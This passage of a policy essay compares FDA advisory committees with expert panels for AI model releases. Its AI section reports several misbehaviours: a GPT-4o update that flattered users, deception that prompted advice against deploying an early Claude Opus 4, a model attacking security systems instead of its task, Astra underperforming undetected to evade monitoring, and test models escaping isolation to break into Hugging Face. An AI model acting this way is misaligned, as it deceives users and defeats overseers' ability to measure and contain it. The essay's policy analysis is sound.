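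Amylyx then submitted further analyses of the same trial, and the FDA reconvened the committee in September. Agency reviewers still found the evidence unpersuasive. But the agency now asked a different question, whether the evidence was sufficient to support approval, and told members they could consider the seriousness of ALS, the lack of good treatments and a larger trial already under way. Billy Dunn also asked Amylyx in public whether it would withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed, and the company said it would. This time the committee voted 7 to 2 in favor. The FDA approved the drug later that month, under the name Relyvrio.

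The larger trial enrolled 664 patients and failed in March 2024 (p = 0.67). Amylyx announced the following month that it would take the drug off the market.

So the first vote was closer to the truth than the second. This counts against the view that the FDA should have reconvened the aducanumab committee, if the aim was a more accurate answer. In September the members had no new trial to consider, but they had a more lenient question, more pressure from patients and a promise that made a mistake seem less serious. Some of them may have voted yes without changing their view of the evidence since March.

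The second meeting did have other benefits. Everyone could see which considerations had changed the outcome, and members could weigh the values involved, such as how much uncertainty dying patients should accept, instead of leaving that to officials. The promise to withdraw also mattered a lot. Because Relyvrio had traditional approval, the FDA could not have used the faster withdrawal procedure for accelerated approvals, but Amylyx made its commitment in front of the committee and kept it. A public meeting on aducanumab might have led to a similar commitment to finish the confirmatory trial sooner. This is only one case, though, and a second panel on another drug could easily have been right to change its mind.

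### Fewer panels, and a proposal to stop voting

The AMX0035 meetings went against a long decline in the FDA's use of advisory committees. Daval's team found that the FDA had referred 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Most of the decline came before the aducanumab dispute, so officials' irritation with that committee cannot explain it. In 2007 Congress had required the FDA to refer each drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain why it had not, but a short explanation satisfied the rule.

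Referring fewer drugs to advisory committees can be reasonable, because a panel takes months of staff time and many drugs have results clear enough that outside experts would add little. But the FDA itself decides which results are clear enough, and the use of plaque as a surrogate was not a routine question for aducanumab or lecanemab.

Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner from 2022 to January 2025, wanted panels to spend more time on discussion and less on voting. The FDA held a public listening session on its committees in June 2024. The argument against votes is that a yes or no leaves out most of what the experts think, and that reporters and investors then treat it as a verdict. The November 2020 votes are a fair example, since many reports said the committee had voted on approval when it had not.

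But the same meeting also supports keeping votes. Without the tallies, the only record of the committee's view would have been a long discussion, which FDA reviewers who favored the drug would have summarized. They could truthfully have written that members expressed a range of opinions on Study 302, but a vote of ten to none is much harder to soften. It seems better to write clearer voting questions and let members explain their answers than to stop holding votes.

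### The inspector general's report

In January 2025 the inspector general published the review that Janet Woodcock had prompted in 2021, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns in 3 of 24 Drugs Reviewed*. The three drugs were aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena, which was meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA withdrew Makena in 2023 after its confirmatory trial failed.

The inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings with companies and define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. Both changes would have helped with aducanumab, but they would not have required the agency to consult outside experts about a surrogate endpoint.

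### The leadership of 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary became commissioner in the spring of 2025, and Vinay Prasad took over the center that regulates vaccines, cell therapies and gene therapies. According to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*, they greatly curtailed advisory committees. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who briefly ran the drug center, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. He thought they took a lot of work and were less necessary now that the agency had begun publishing its rejection letters.

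A rejection letter is a poor substitute for an advisory panel, at least in cases like aducanumab. The letter appears after the decision and gives only the FDA's reasons, and the FDA doesn't write one when it approves a drug.

No panel met on a drug application for about nine months, until one considered two AstraZeneca cancer drugs on 1 May 2026. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, counted only two meetings about drug approvals in the Makary era. That count looks too low, because panels had considered Zusduri and Blenrep in 2025, but the number of meetings did fall. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official who oversaw the committees, accused Makary and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, of disparaging the experts as tools of industry.

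Prasad left around the time of the AstraZeneca meeting, and Makary left soon afterwards. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner in May, and Karim Mikhail, the acting head of Prasad's old center, both said publicly that they wanted more panels. BioSpace quoted Nicholas Richardson, a former FDA deputy director, calling the late-July meetings on cell and gene therapies "a direct result of changes in leadership". The law had not changed, and whether outside experts reviewed a drug in public depended mostly on who was running the agency that year.

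Three panels met within eight days that July, and the FDA's own scientists argued for the restrictive answer at each.

| | Peptides, 23–24 July | Deramiocel, 29 July | RP1, 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Various, including wounds and ulcerative colitis | Heart disease in Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Advanced melanoma |
| What the FDA asked | Should pharmacies be allowed to compound them? | Does the main trial provide substantial evidence of effectiveness? | Are the trial's results "evaluable and clinically meaningful"? |
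| FDA staff's view | Against | Skeptical | Skeptical |
| Panel's vote | In favor of six of seven, narrowly | 9 to 3 against | 10 to 3 in favor |
| FDA's decision | Still needed after the vote | Rejected, November 2026 | Accelerated approval, August 2026 |

### The peptide panel

Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and wellness influencers promote injections of some of them for healing, energy or weight loss. Companies have not rigorously tested most of these products, and the FDA has not approved them as drugs. In July, the Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee had to advise whether seven peptides should go on the list of ingredients that compounding pharmacies may use when they mix medicines for individual patients. For that list, the FDA considers how well scientists have characterized a substance, how long pharmacies have used it, and the available evidence on its safety and effectiveness,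 but it does not require the trials that a new drug needs.

*FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the FDA had barred four of the peptides three years earlier because of safety concerns. The panel backed all four on the first day. The votes on BPC-157 (for ulcerative colitis) and KPV (for wounds and inflammation) were both 8 to 6 with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). By the end of the second day, the panel had endorsed six of the seven peptides (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list*). *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) called it highly unusual for a committee to vote against the advice of FDA staff.

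The panel's membership had been in dispute for weeks. On 29 June, when the agency posted the meeting materials, the Associated Press published Perrone (2026), *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. Kennedy, who heads the department that includes the FDA, had supported easier access to peptides. The votes were 8 to 6, so a single member switching from yes to no would have produced a tie, and the choice of one or two members could have decided the result.

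This is nearly the reverse of what happened with aducanumab. In 2020 the FDA slanted the questions but not the panel, and members could see this and object. When the members themselves are sympathetic, the vote tally doesn't reveal the slant. People who wanted the FDA to give panels more weight after aducanumab would presumably not want it to defer to this one.

The FDA still had to sign off, as ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026) reported. Adding an ingredient to the list also requires a regulation, with a public comment period that gives critics another chance to object.

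### The Duchenne panel

Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the muscle-wasting disease that eteplirsen treats, also weakens the heart, and heart disease is now a leading cause of death in these patients. Capricor Therapeutics hopes to slow that damage with its therapy deramiocel, an infusion of cells grown from donated hearts. BioSpace's *Capricor Plunges on FDA Rejection of DMD Cell Therapy* reported that Prasad canceled a planned panel on the therapy in 2025. The FDA rejected deramiocel that July. In December 2025, Capricor announced that HOPE-3, a larger placebo-controlled trial, had succeeded.

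FDA reviewers concluded that it had failed. In the briefing document for the meeting, the FDA (2026) explained that after the blinded part of the trial ended, Capricor changed how it defined the main outcomes, which statistical methods it used and how it filled in missing data. When reviewers applied the plan Capricor had written before the trial began, the drug did not differ significantly from placebo on either arm function or the heart's pumping ability.

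They raised other problems similar to those with aducanumab. Allergic-type reactions occurred in 42% of treated patients and 15% of those on placebo, so patients and doctors might have guessed who was getting the drug. Two readers scoring the same heart scans differed by about 3 percentage points on average, a large error when the drug's effect is small. Capricor had also switched partway from a consensus of readers to one reader.

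Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, told the panel that using the old plan was like a professor grading "an early draft you have never even submitted", according to *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor’s DMD cell therapy amid data dispute* (Barrie, 2026). During the meeting, *The Lancet* published the trial results, analyzed under the later plan. Rao also thought the FDA's choice was harsh for a rare and devastating disease, and noted that Capricor said it had sent the agency versions of the plan and received no objections. The FDA said in its briefing document that it had not received the final version before the application.

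The FDA's position seems stronger. Companies fix their analysis plans in advance so that they cannot choose a method after seeing which one works, and Capricor's results depended on which method was used. Janet Wittes, a biostatistician on the panel, said the data were "dependent on one or two people". Publication in a good journal doesn't add much reassurance if including or excluding a couple of patients can turn a success into a failure.

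The panel voted 9 to 3 that HOPE-3 did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness for the heart condition. The question explicitly used the legal standard for approval, which the FDA had avoided doing in November 2020. The panel discussed arm function, HOPE-3's primary outcome, but did not vote on it, so the tally does not show members' views on the evidence for the rest of the disease. The aducanumab vote also left a question open, which the FDA decided on its own.

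This time the FDA followed its advisers' recommendation. It had planned to decide by 22 August, but moved the deadline to 22 November after Capricor submitted two-year follow-up results and more analyses (CGTLive, *FDA Extends Deramiocel Review for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, 2026). On 20 November Capricor announced that the FDA had rejected the drug. In an unusual public statement, the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the trial's blinding rules (Wu, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, 2026). Capricor stood by its data and maintained that both of its trials had met their main goals (pharmaphorum, *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy*).

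Capricor's shares fell by about 70% when the briefing document came out, before the vote, and closed slightly above that lower price on the day of the meeting. Investors seem to have learned more from the FDA's written criticism than from the experts' response, which is some evidence that getting rid of votes would not calm the markets.

### The melanoma panel

RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumors, where it kills cancer cells and is supposed to alert the immune system to the rest. Its maker, Replimune, tested it together with nivolumab, an approved immunotherapy, in patients whose cancer had grown despite drugs of that type. Everyone in the trial received both. The FDA rejected the application in July 2025 and again in April 2026.

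In a second article on the July meetings, Rao set out the agency's objections. No group had received nivolumab alone, so nobody could say how much of the effect came from RP1. Doctors had injected the tumors they later measured, so shrinkage might show only a local effect. They had also removed or re-injected some tumors, and had reclassified some apparent growth as something else after examining the tissue.

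Replimune reported that tumors had shrunk substantially in 33.6% of patients and that these responses lasted a median of 24.8 months. The FDA's stricter analysis did not count responses in patients who had no uninjected tumor to measure. That reduced the response rate to 15.7%, or 22 of 140 patients, and the median duration to 14.1 months, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Insights from the July 30 Cellular, Tissue and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee*.

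The panel voted 10 to 3 that the results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". Members who voted yes accepted most of the FDA's criticisms but were persuaded by the lack of other treatments, a plausible signal that the drug was having some effect, and a randomized confirmatory trial already running. Those who voted no thought the measurements too unreliable and worried about exposing patients to risk for an unproven benefit.

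The question was less demanding than the one the same committee had faced the day before. Results can be meaningful without amounting to substantial evidence, and the FDA had rejected RP1 for lack of substantial evidence. The wording also combined two questions, so members had to vote no whether they thought the results uninterpretable or interpretable but unimpressive. The different questions may explain some of the contrast between the votes of 9 to 3 against and 10 to 3 in favor, though the two drugs also differed in kind. Tumors rarely shrink on their own, whereas a slower decline in heart function is hard to recognize without a sound comparison with placebo.

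A week later the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval, saying it had considered input from clinical experts and patient advocates. The response rate on the label is 24.2%, about midway between the company's figure and the agency reviewers' figure. Results from the confirmatory trial are due in late 2027, according to BioPharma Dive's *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (2026).

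RP1 is better evidence of a panel's influence than the overall agreement rates. The FDA had rejected the drug twice, and its reviewers still argued against approval at the meeting, but the agency approved it a week after the panel voted in favor. However, Prasad had left between the second rejection and the approval, and the new leaders might have approved the drug anyway and used the meeting to explain the reversal.

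The FDA's handling of RP1 also shows what it could have done with aducanumab. The agency brought a disputed accelerated approval to a panel, let its skeptical reviewers present their case in person, and approved the drug with a confirmatory trial well under way. It won't be clear whether the agency made the right decision until that trial's results are available.

### Who gets to advise

Only two of the melanoma panel's 14 voting members belonged to the standing committee, according to BioCentury's *FDA built advisory committee around Replimune controversies* (2026). The other 12, far more than the usual half, were temporary members the FDA added for their knowledge of melanoma, trial design or radiology. The standing committee had only four members left, and the FDA's draft roster marks one of them as not attending.

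Specialists chosen for one drug probably understand it better. But they serve at the agency's invitation for a single day and have not considered earlier cases together. Kesselheim could recognize a pattern in 2021 because he had also voted on eteplirsen. Richardson told BioSpace that he wanted more continuity for this reason, and Pitts warned that filling every seat does not mean finding the right people.

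On 30 September 2026 the FDA opened a recruitment drive that might help fill the empty seats. It published one notice for scientific members on all committees with current or expected vacancies, and another for consumer representatives. Diamantas said he wanted people "on the forefront of their fields". The drive sought more candidates but left officials as free as before to choose among them, and critics had seen that freedom as the problem with the peptide panel.

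Less than three weeks later, Kanter and Mankowitz published a study of how often patient and consumer representatives have ties to groups that drug companies fund. Millman reports that patient representatives with such ties were most common on the heart and kidney committee, where they attended 52% of meetings. The FDA proposed in 2016 that members disclose relationships that could look like conflicts, but it probably does not learn of all of them. Publishing these affiliations before each meeting would be cheap and would matter more now that the agency is looking for new consumer representatives. Excluding everyone with a tie would be harder to defend, because for some diseases the only organized patients belong to groups that take industry money.

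Diamantas is leaving too. BioPharma Dive's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026) reported that on 30 November Kennedy named Brenner, who has held the post before, as the next acting commissioner, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job. Reviving the panels was largely Diamantas and Mikhail's policy, and no rule requires Brenner to continue it.

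## How much weight expert panels should carry in AI release decisions

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, on advice from their own staff and directors. As of December 2026, none of the main advisory bodies closely resembles an FDA committee, where outside experts vote publicly on a stated question. The aducanumab case is a good argument for requiring developers to publish the advice they receive and to consult their advisers again if they change their grounds for a release. It is a weaker argument for binding votes, because the FDA accepted the committee's answer on traditional approval and then approved the drug on another basis.

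### Who gives advice now

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews its most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The capabilities report covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

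The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group may consult outside experts but does not have to. It also depends on other staff for its evidence, and their status is disputed. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but that OpenAI maintains the team still exists.

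A second body, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has more power. In 2024 it became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). It now belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the commercial company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can halt a release under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated. Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay without pushback.

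That is decent evidence that the committee matters, but OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee stepped in. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that it has dedicated staff. Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board.

At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final release decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors, usually receive the report after those two have approved it. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already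 pose similar risks.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public report omits information needed to judge the risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. The written rules protect the reviewers' independence fairly well. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and apart from confidential information they can publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

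Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind relies on internal councils and gives no outside body a vote. When a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, three councils may review and approve the company's plans: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts is the closest of these bodies to an FDA committee in membership, but not in role. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects experts who are independent of AI companies, and it set out in 2025 to recruit 60. They advise the EU's AI Office and can alert it if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. The panel does not vote on releases, and a company does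 not need its opinion before launching a model.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | What becomes public | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designate | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's test results and reasons, though not necessarily the group's recommendation | The chief executive or a designate, and the board |
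| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, from among its directors | Safety processes, and reports it requests | Very little | Unclear, because the contract terms are not public |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions | The reviewers' own written findings | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
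| Google DeepMind's councils | Google and Google DeepMind | Test results and plans for reducing risk | Google's summaries, with no duty to publish the councils' views | The framework does not specify |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Material from the AI Office, and documents the Commission agrees to request from companies | Members' declarations of interest, with no duty to publish alerts | The Commission, which decides whether to act |

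### Advice that developers bypassed or overrode

Few cases of overridden advice are publicly known, partly because little of the advice is published. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major deployments. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in June 2024 that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed that some small tests had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Outsiders learned of the tests about a year and a half afterward, and only because a former employee disclosed them.

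OpenAI documented a clearer case. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, even though some of its expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. It released the update because automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a public review that May, the company said that releasing it over the testers' concerns was "the wrong call". The testers had only a vague impression to set against favorable numbers, and nobody had given that impression any particular weight.

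OpenAI also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. When it formed the council in October 2025, the company said it remained responsible for its own decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the council's members unanimously objected when OpenAI told them in January that it was going ahead with erotic chats for adults. OpenAI had decided against its advisers, but it then delayed the feature and later shelved it. The council's advice may or may not have been the reason.

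Outside advice has sometimes worked better. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, and launched a later version after further training. Apollo's published assessment covered only the early version, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word that it had mostly fixed the problem.

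### Astra, a release justified by its safeguards

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra came closest to the FDA's change of grounds in the aducanumab case, although OpenAI was much more open about it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In that situation, OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that on 18 August OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

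OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released the model two days later. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had not updated the framework first, and so was improvising the safeguards instead of checking them against a standard written in advance.

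OpenAI's defense is reasonable but limited. The framework has always allowed safeguards to offset a dangerous capability, and the company presented evidence that Astra's safeguards were better than its predecessor's. In a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. In another test, the predecessor tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

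But the second result needed more explanation than it first got. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how that test related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". How a test relates to training is an obvious question about any good score, so an outside panel would probably have asked it, and could have done so before the release.

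### A hypothetical panel

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks 11 outside experts whether its tests show that a new model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. They vote no, nine to two. A month later the developer releases the model anyway. It says it no longer relies on the model lacking this capability, because filters block dangerous requests and monitors catch users who get around them.

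As with aducanumab, the decision does not formally contradict the vote, because a model can have a dangerous capability that hardly anyone can reach. Weak filters would be enough if the model almost certainly lacked the capability, but the panel's doubts mean it may well have it. The filters therefore have to be good, and nobody has asked the panel about them.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the unasked question. Suppose the experts think there is a 40% chance that the model has the capability, and the developer finds that its safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts. The chance that a single attempt gets someone dangerous help is then 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.4%. But if the model has the capability and a determined person makes 50 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Multiplying this by the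 40% chance that the model has the capability gives an overall chance of about 16%.

Neither figure is a good estimate of the real risk. The developer can ban a suspicious user after the first few attempts, but a trick that works once will often work again and can spread online, so attempts are not independent. Someone who gets an answer from a model also still has much to do before they have a weapon. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of 40 entirely because of an assumption about safeguards, which the panel never examined.

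### If the panel only advises

If the panel's role is only to advise, the developer has done nothing wrong. It asked a question, considered the answer and made its own decision, much as OpenAI's leadership can after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

The best case for this rule is that it keeps responsibility in one place. The developer knows the model better than experts who meet for a day, has to weigh benefits that the panel was not asked about, and can be sued if the model causes harm. Experts may also speak more freely when their advice has no direct consequences and will not appear in a newspaper. There is also little evidence that panels are more accurate than the people they advise. For example, the FDA's committee on the ALS drug AMX0035 was closer to the truth in its first vote than in its second.

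The developer chooses the question, holds the evidence and profits from the release. In the hypothetical, it could truthfully announce that it had consulted 11 independent experts without saying what they told it. If the advice is also private, outsiders can't tell whether the developer had a good answer to its advisers or ignored them. This may not matter much for minor releases, but the arrangement seems too weak for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

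### If the developer must publish its reasons and ask again

A middle rule would leave the decision with the developer but require it to publish the question, the vote and its reasons for any departure from the advice. If the release came to depend on an important claim that the panel had not examined, the developer would also have to put that claim to the panel before going ahead. In the hypothetical, it would have to ask the panel whether the safeguards suffice. It could still release the model if the panel again voted no.

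This rule fits the aducanumab case best. The FDA published its reasons, so its main failure was that it didn't ask the committee about the surrogate. A duty to ask again would have required officials to do so before the approval.

Parts of the rule already exist. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it published which of its outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why (METR, 2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was one of those reviewers. Anthropic has a requirement that is even closer to the rule. Its board and the Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, so a change in the argument changes who must agree. The same idea could apply to other changes of argument, and to outside experts.

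A developer could try to avoid the duty by asking the panel a question so broad that it covers every ground, such as whether the model is safe to release overall. Separate votes on capabilities and safeguards would mostly prevent this, and OpenAI already writes separate reports on them. A developer could also keep asking until the panel says yes. The second vote on AMX0035 shows this risk is real. Publishing every vote would let people see when this happens, though it would not stop it.

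Publishing a detailed account of how safeguards fail would help attackers. Anthropic's policy sensibly addresses this by having outside reviewers read a nearly complete report and publish an opinion on whether the company was right about what it withheld from the public. A panel could likewise publish its vote and general reasons while keeping working jailbreaks secret.

Enforcement is the bigger weakness, because a company can rewrite or ignore its own rules. California law partly addresses this. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, tied to legal requirements in California and the EU, and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its own commitments there. If a developer put the duty to ask again in such a document, ignoring it could have legal consequences. The critics found, however, that OpenAI's new document omits the Safety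 Advisory Group's responsibility for judging safeguards. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

### If the vote is binding

Only a binding vote could stop a developer determined to go ahead. The case for one is strongest when the possible harm is huge, irreversible and falls on people who never agreed to the risk. A company under competitive pressure may sincerely convince itself that a release is justified, and publishing its reasons afterwards would not help the victims. A veto may also be workable, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee apparently already has one and, by Kolter's account, has delayed models without conflict.

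However, a binding vote constrains a developer only on the question asked. If the panel's answer in the hypothetical were binding, the developer could not claim that the model lacked the capability, but it could still cite the model's safeguards to justify releasing it. Binding votes would not have stopped the accelerated approval of aducanumab either. A binding rule would need to include the same duty to ask the panel again, or require the panel to vote on the release itself.

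A vote on the release itself would amount to a license, and companies and governments would have far more reason to fight over seats on a panel with a veto. The dispute over the FDA's peptide panel shows how much a couple of appointments can matter even when the vote is only advisory. The experts might also become too cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice the benefits of a model they had blocked. If the vote bound only some developers, the others could release similar models anyway.

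The middle rule therefore seems the best default. A binding vote might be justified for a narrow class of irreversible releases, if a public authority chose the panel's members and there was a way to appeal. Whether it is justified depends a lot on how well panels can judge AI models, and experience with drug panels is only a rough guide to that.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

People have proposed regulating AI like drugs for about a decade. Andrew Tutt suggested a federal agency for dangerous algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, examined the idea in detail in *Safe before sale* (2023). They were drawn to the FDA's approach because it puts the burden of proof on the company and lets the regulator examine the evidence throughout development.

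Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that simply copying drug approval would work badly for the most capable AI models. The product is hard to define when developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. Nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to assign them probabilities, and the harms can spread beyond the people who use the product. They did not reject approval rules altogether, but thought regulators would first have to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

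The most serious problem for an AI release panel is probably that most dangerous capabilities have no agreed measure or test. The November committee could argue about Study 302 because everyone accepted the CDR-SB as a reasonable measure and a randomized trial as the right test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, as a goal, and notes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

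Controlled trials are sometimes possible. The Claude Opus 4 system card describes a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high. But a score on a written plan is a surrogate endpoint, and nobody can ethically run the trial that would show how well it predicts the real outcome. In almost every case, a panel on AI would have to judge whether the surrogate is good enough, a question the FDA never put to its committee.

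A drug company tries to prove that an effect exists, while an AI developer often has to show that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI treats any test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts might bring out more. A model can also deliberately underperform. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do so without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The hypothetical panel may therefore have to answer "not shown" to its first question for nearly every capable model. If so, the panel would be most useful in answering its second question, about safeguards.

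Speed is a real problem, but it is often exaggerated. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical, which left no time for a panel to meet. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had warned publicly by 18 August that the model might be Critical. That was 16 days before the release, slightly longer than the notice the FDA must give of a meeting. A standing panel that already had access to the evidence could have met in that time, but it could not meet for every update. Within a month of Astra's release, OpenAI had added two more models and a line of always-on agents to the same system card. A workable rule would require a panel meeting only when a developer crosses a new threshold or changes its safety argument.

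Access to evidence matters more than speed. The FDA can demand a company's trial data and has statisticians, such as Tristan Massie, who reanalyze it. AI developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own models and usually decide which outsiders see it. OpenAI reviewed METR's text about gpt-oss before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR said its conclusions did not change, but the developer still had a say in what its reviewer could tell the public.

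OpenAI's relationship with outside reviewers became more contentious in October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact with METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had worked within its norms and that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. The company told the Associated Press that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the episode shows how much outside review can depend on a few employees' freedom to talk.

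OpenAI did bring in outside assessors the next month. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to work on site, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If the arrangement lasts, these groups could examine the evidence independently and tell an AI panel what the company's presentation leaves out, roughly as Massie did for the November committee. The arrangement would be safer if the developer could not end their access when it disliked their findings.

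AI products also vary much more than drugs in how easily a developer can withdraw them. OpenAI began to reverse the flattering update to GPT-4o within three days, whereas aducanumab stayed on the market for more than two years. When a model runs on the developer's own computers and the likely harms are minor, a mistaken release is fairly easy to correct, and advice alone may be enough. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. The hypothetical developer could not then rely on filters and monitors, so the panel's first answer would be the one that mattered. A binding vote makes the most sense for this narrow class of releases.

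AI models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". A panel that met only to consider releases would not have been involved in that decision. In drug regulation, by contrast, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug in people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. In September OpenAI proposed a similar check for AI, though without a vote by outside experts. It argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from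 rewards.
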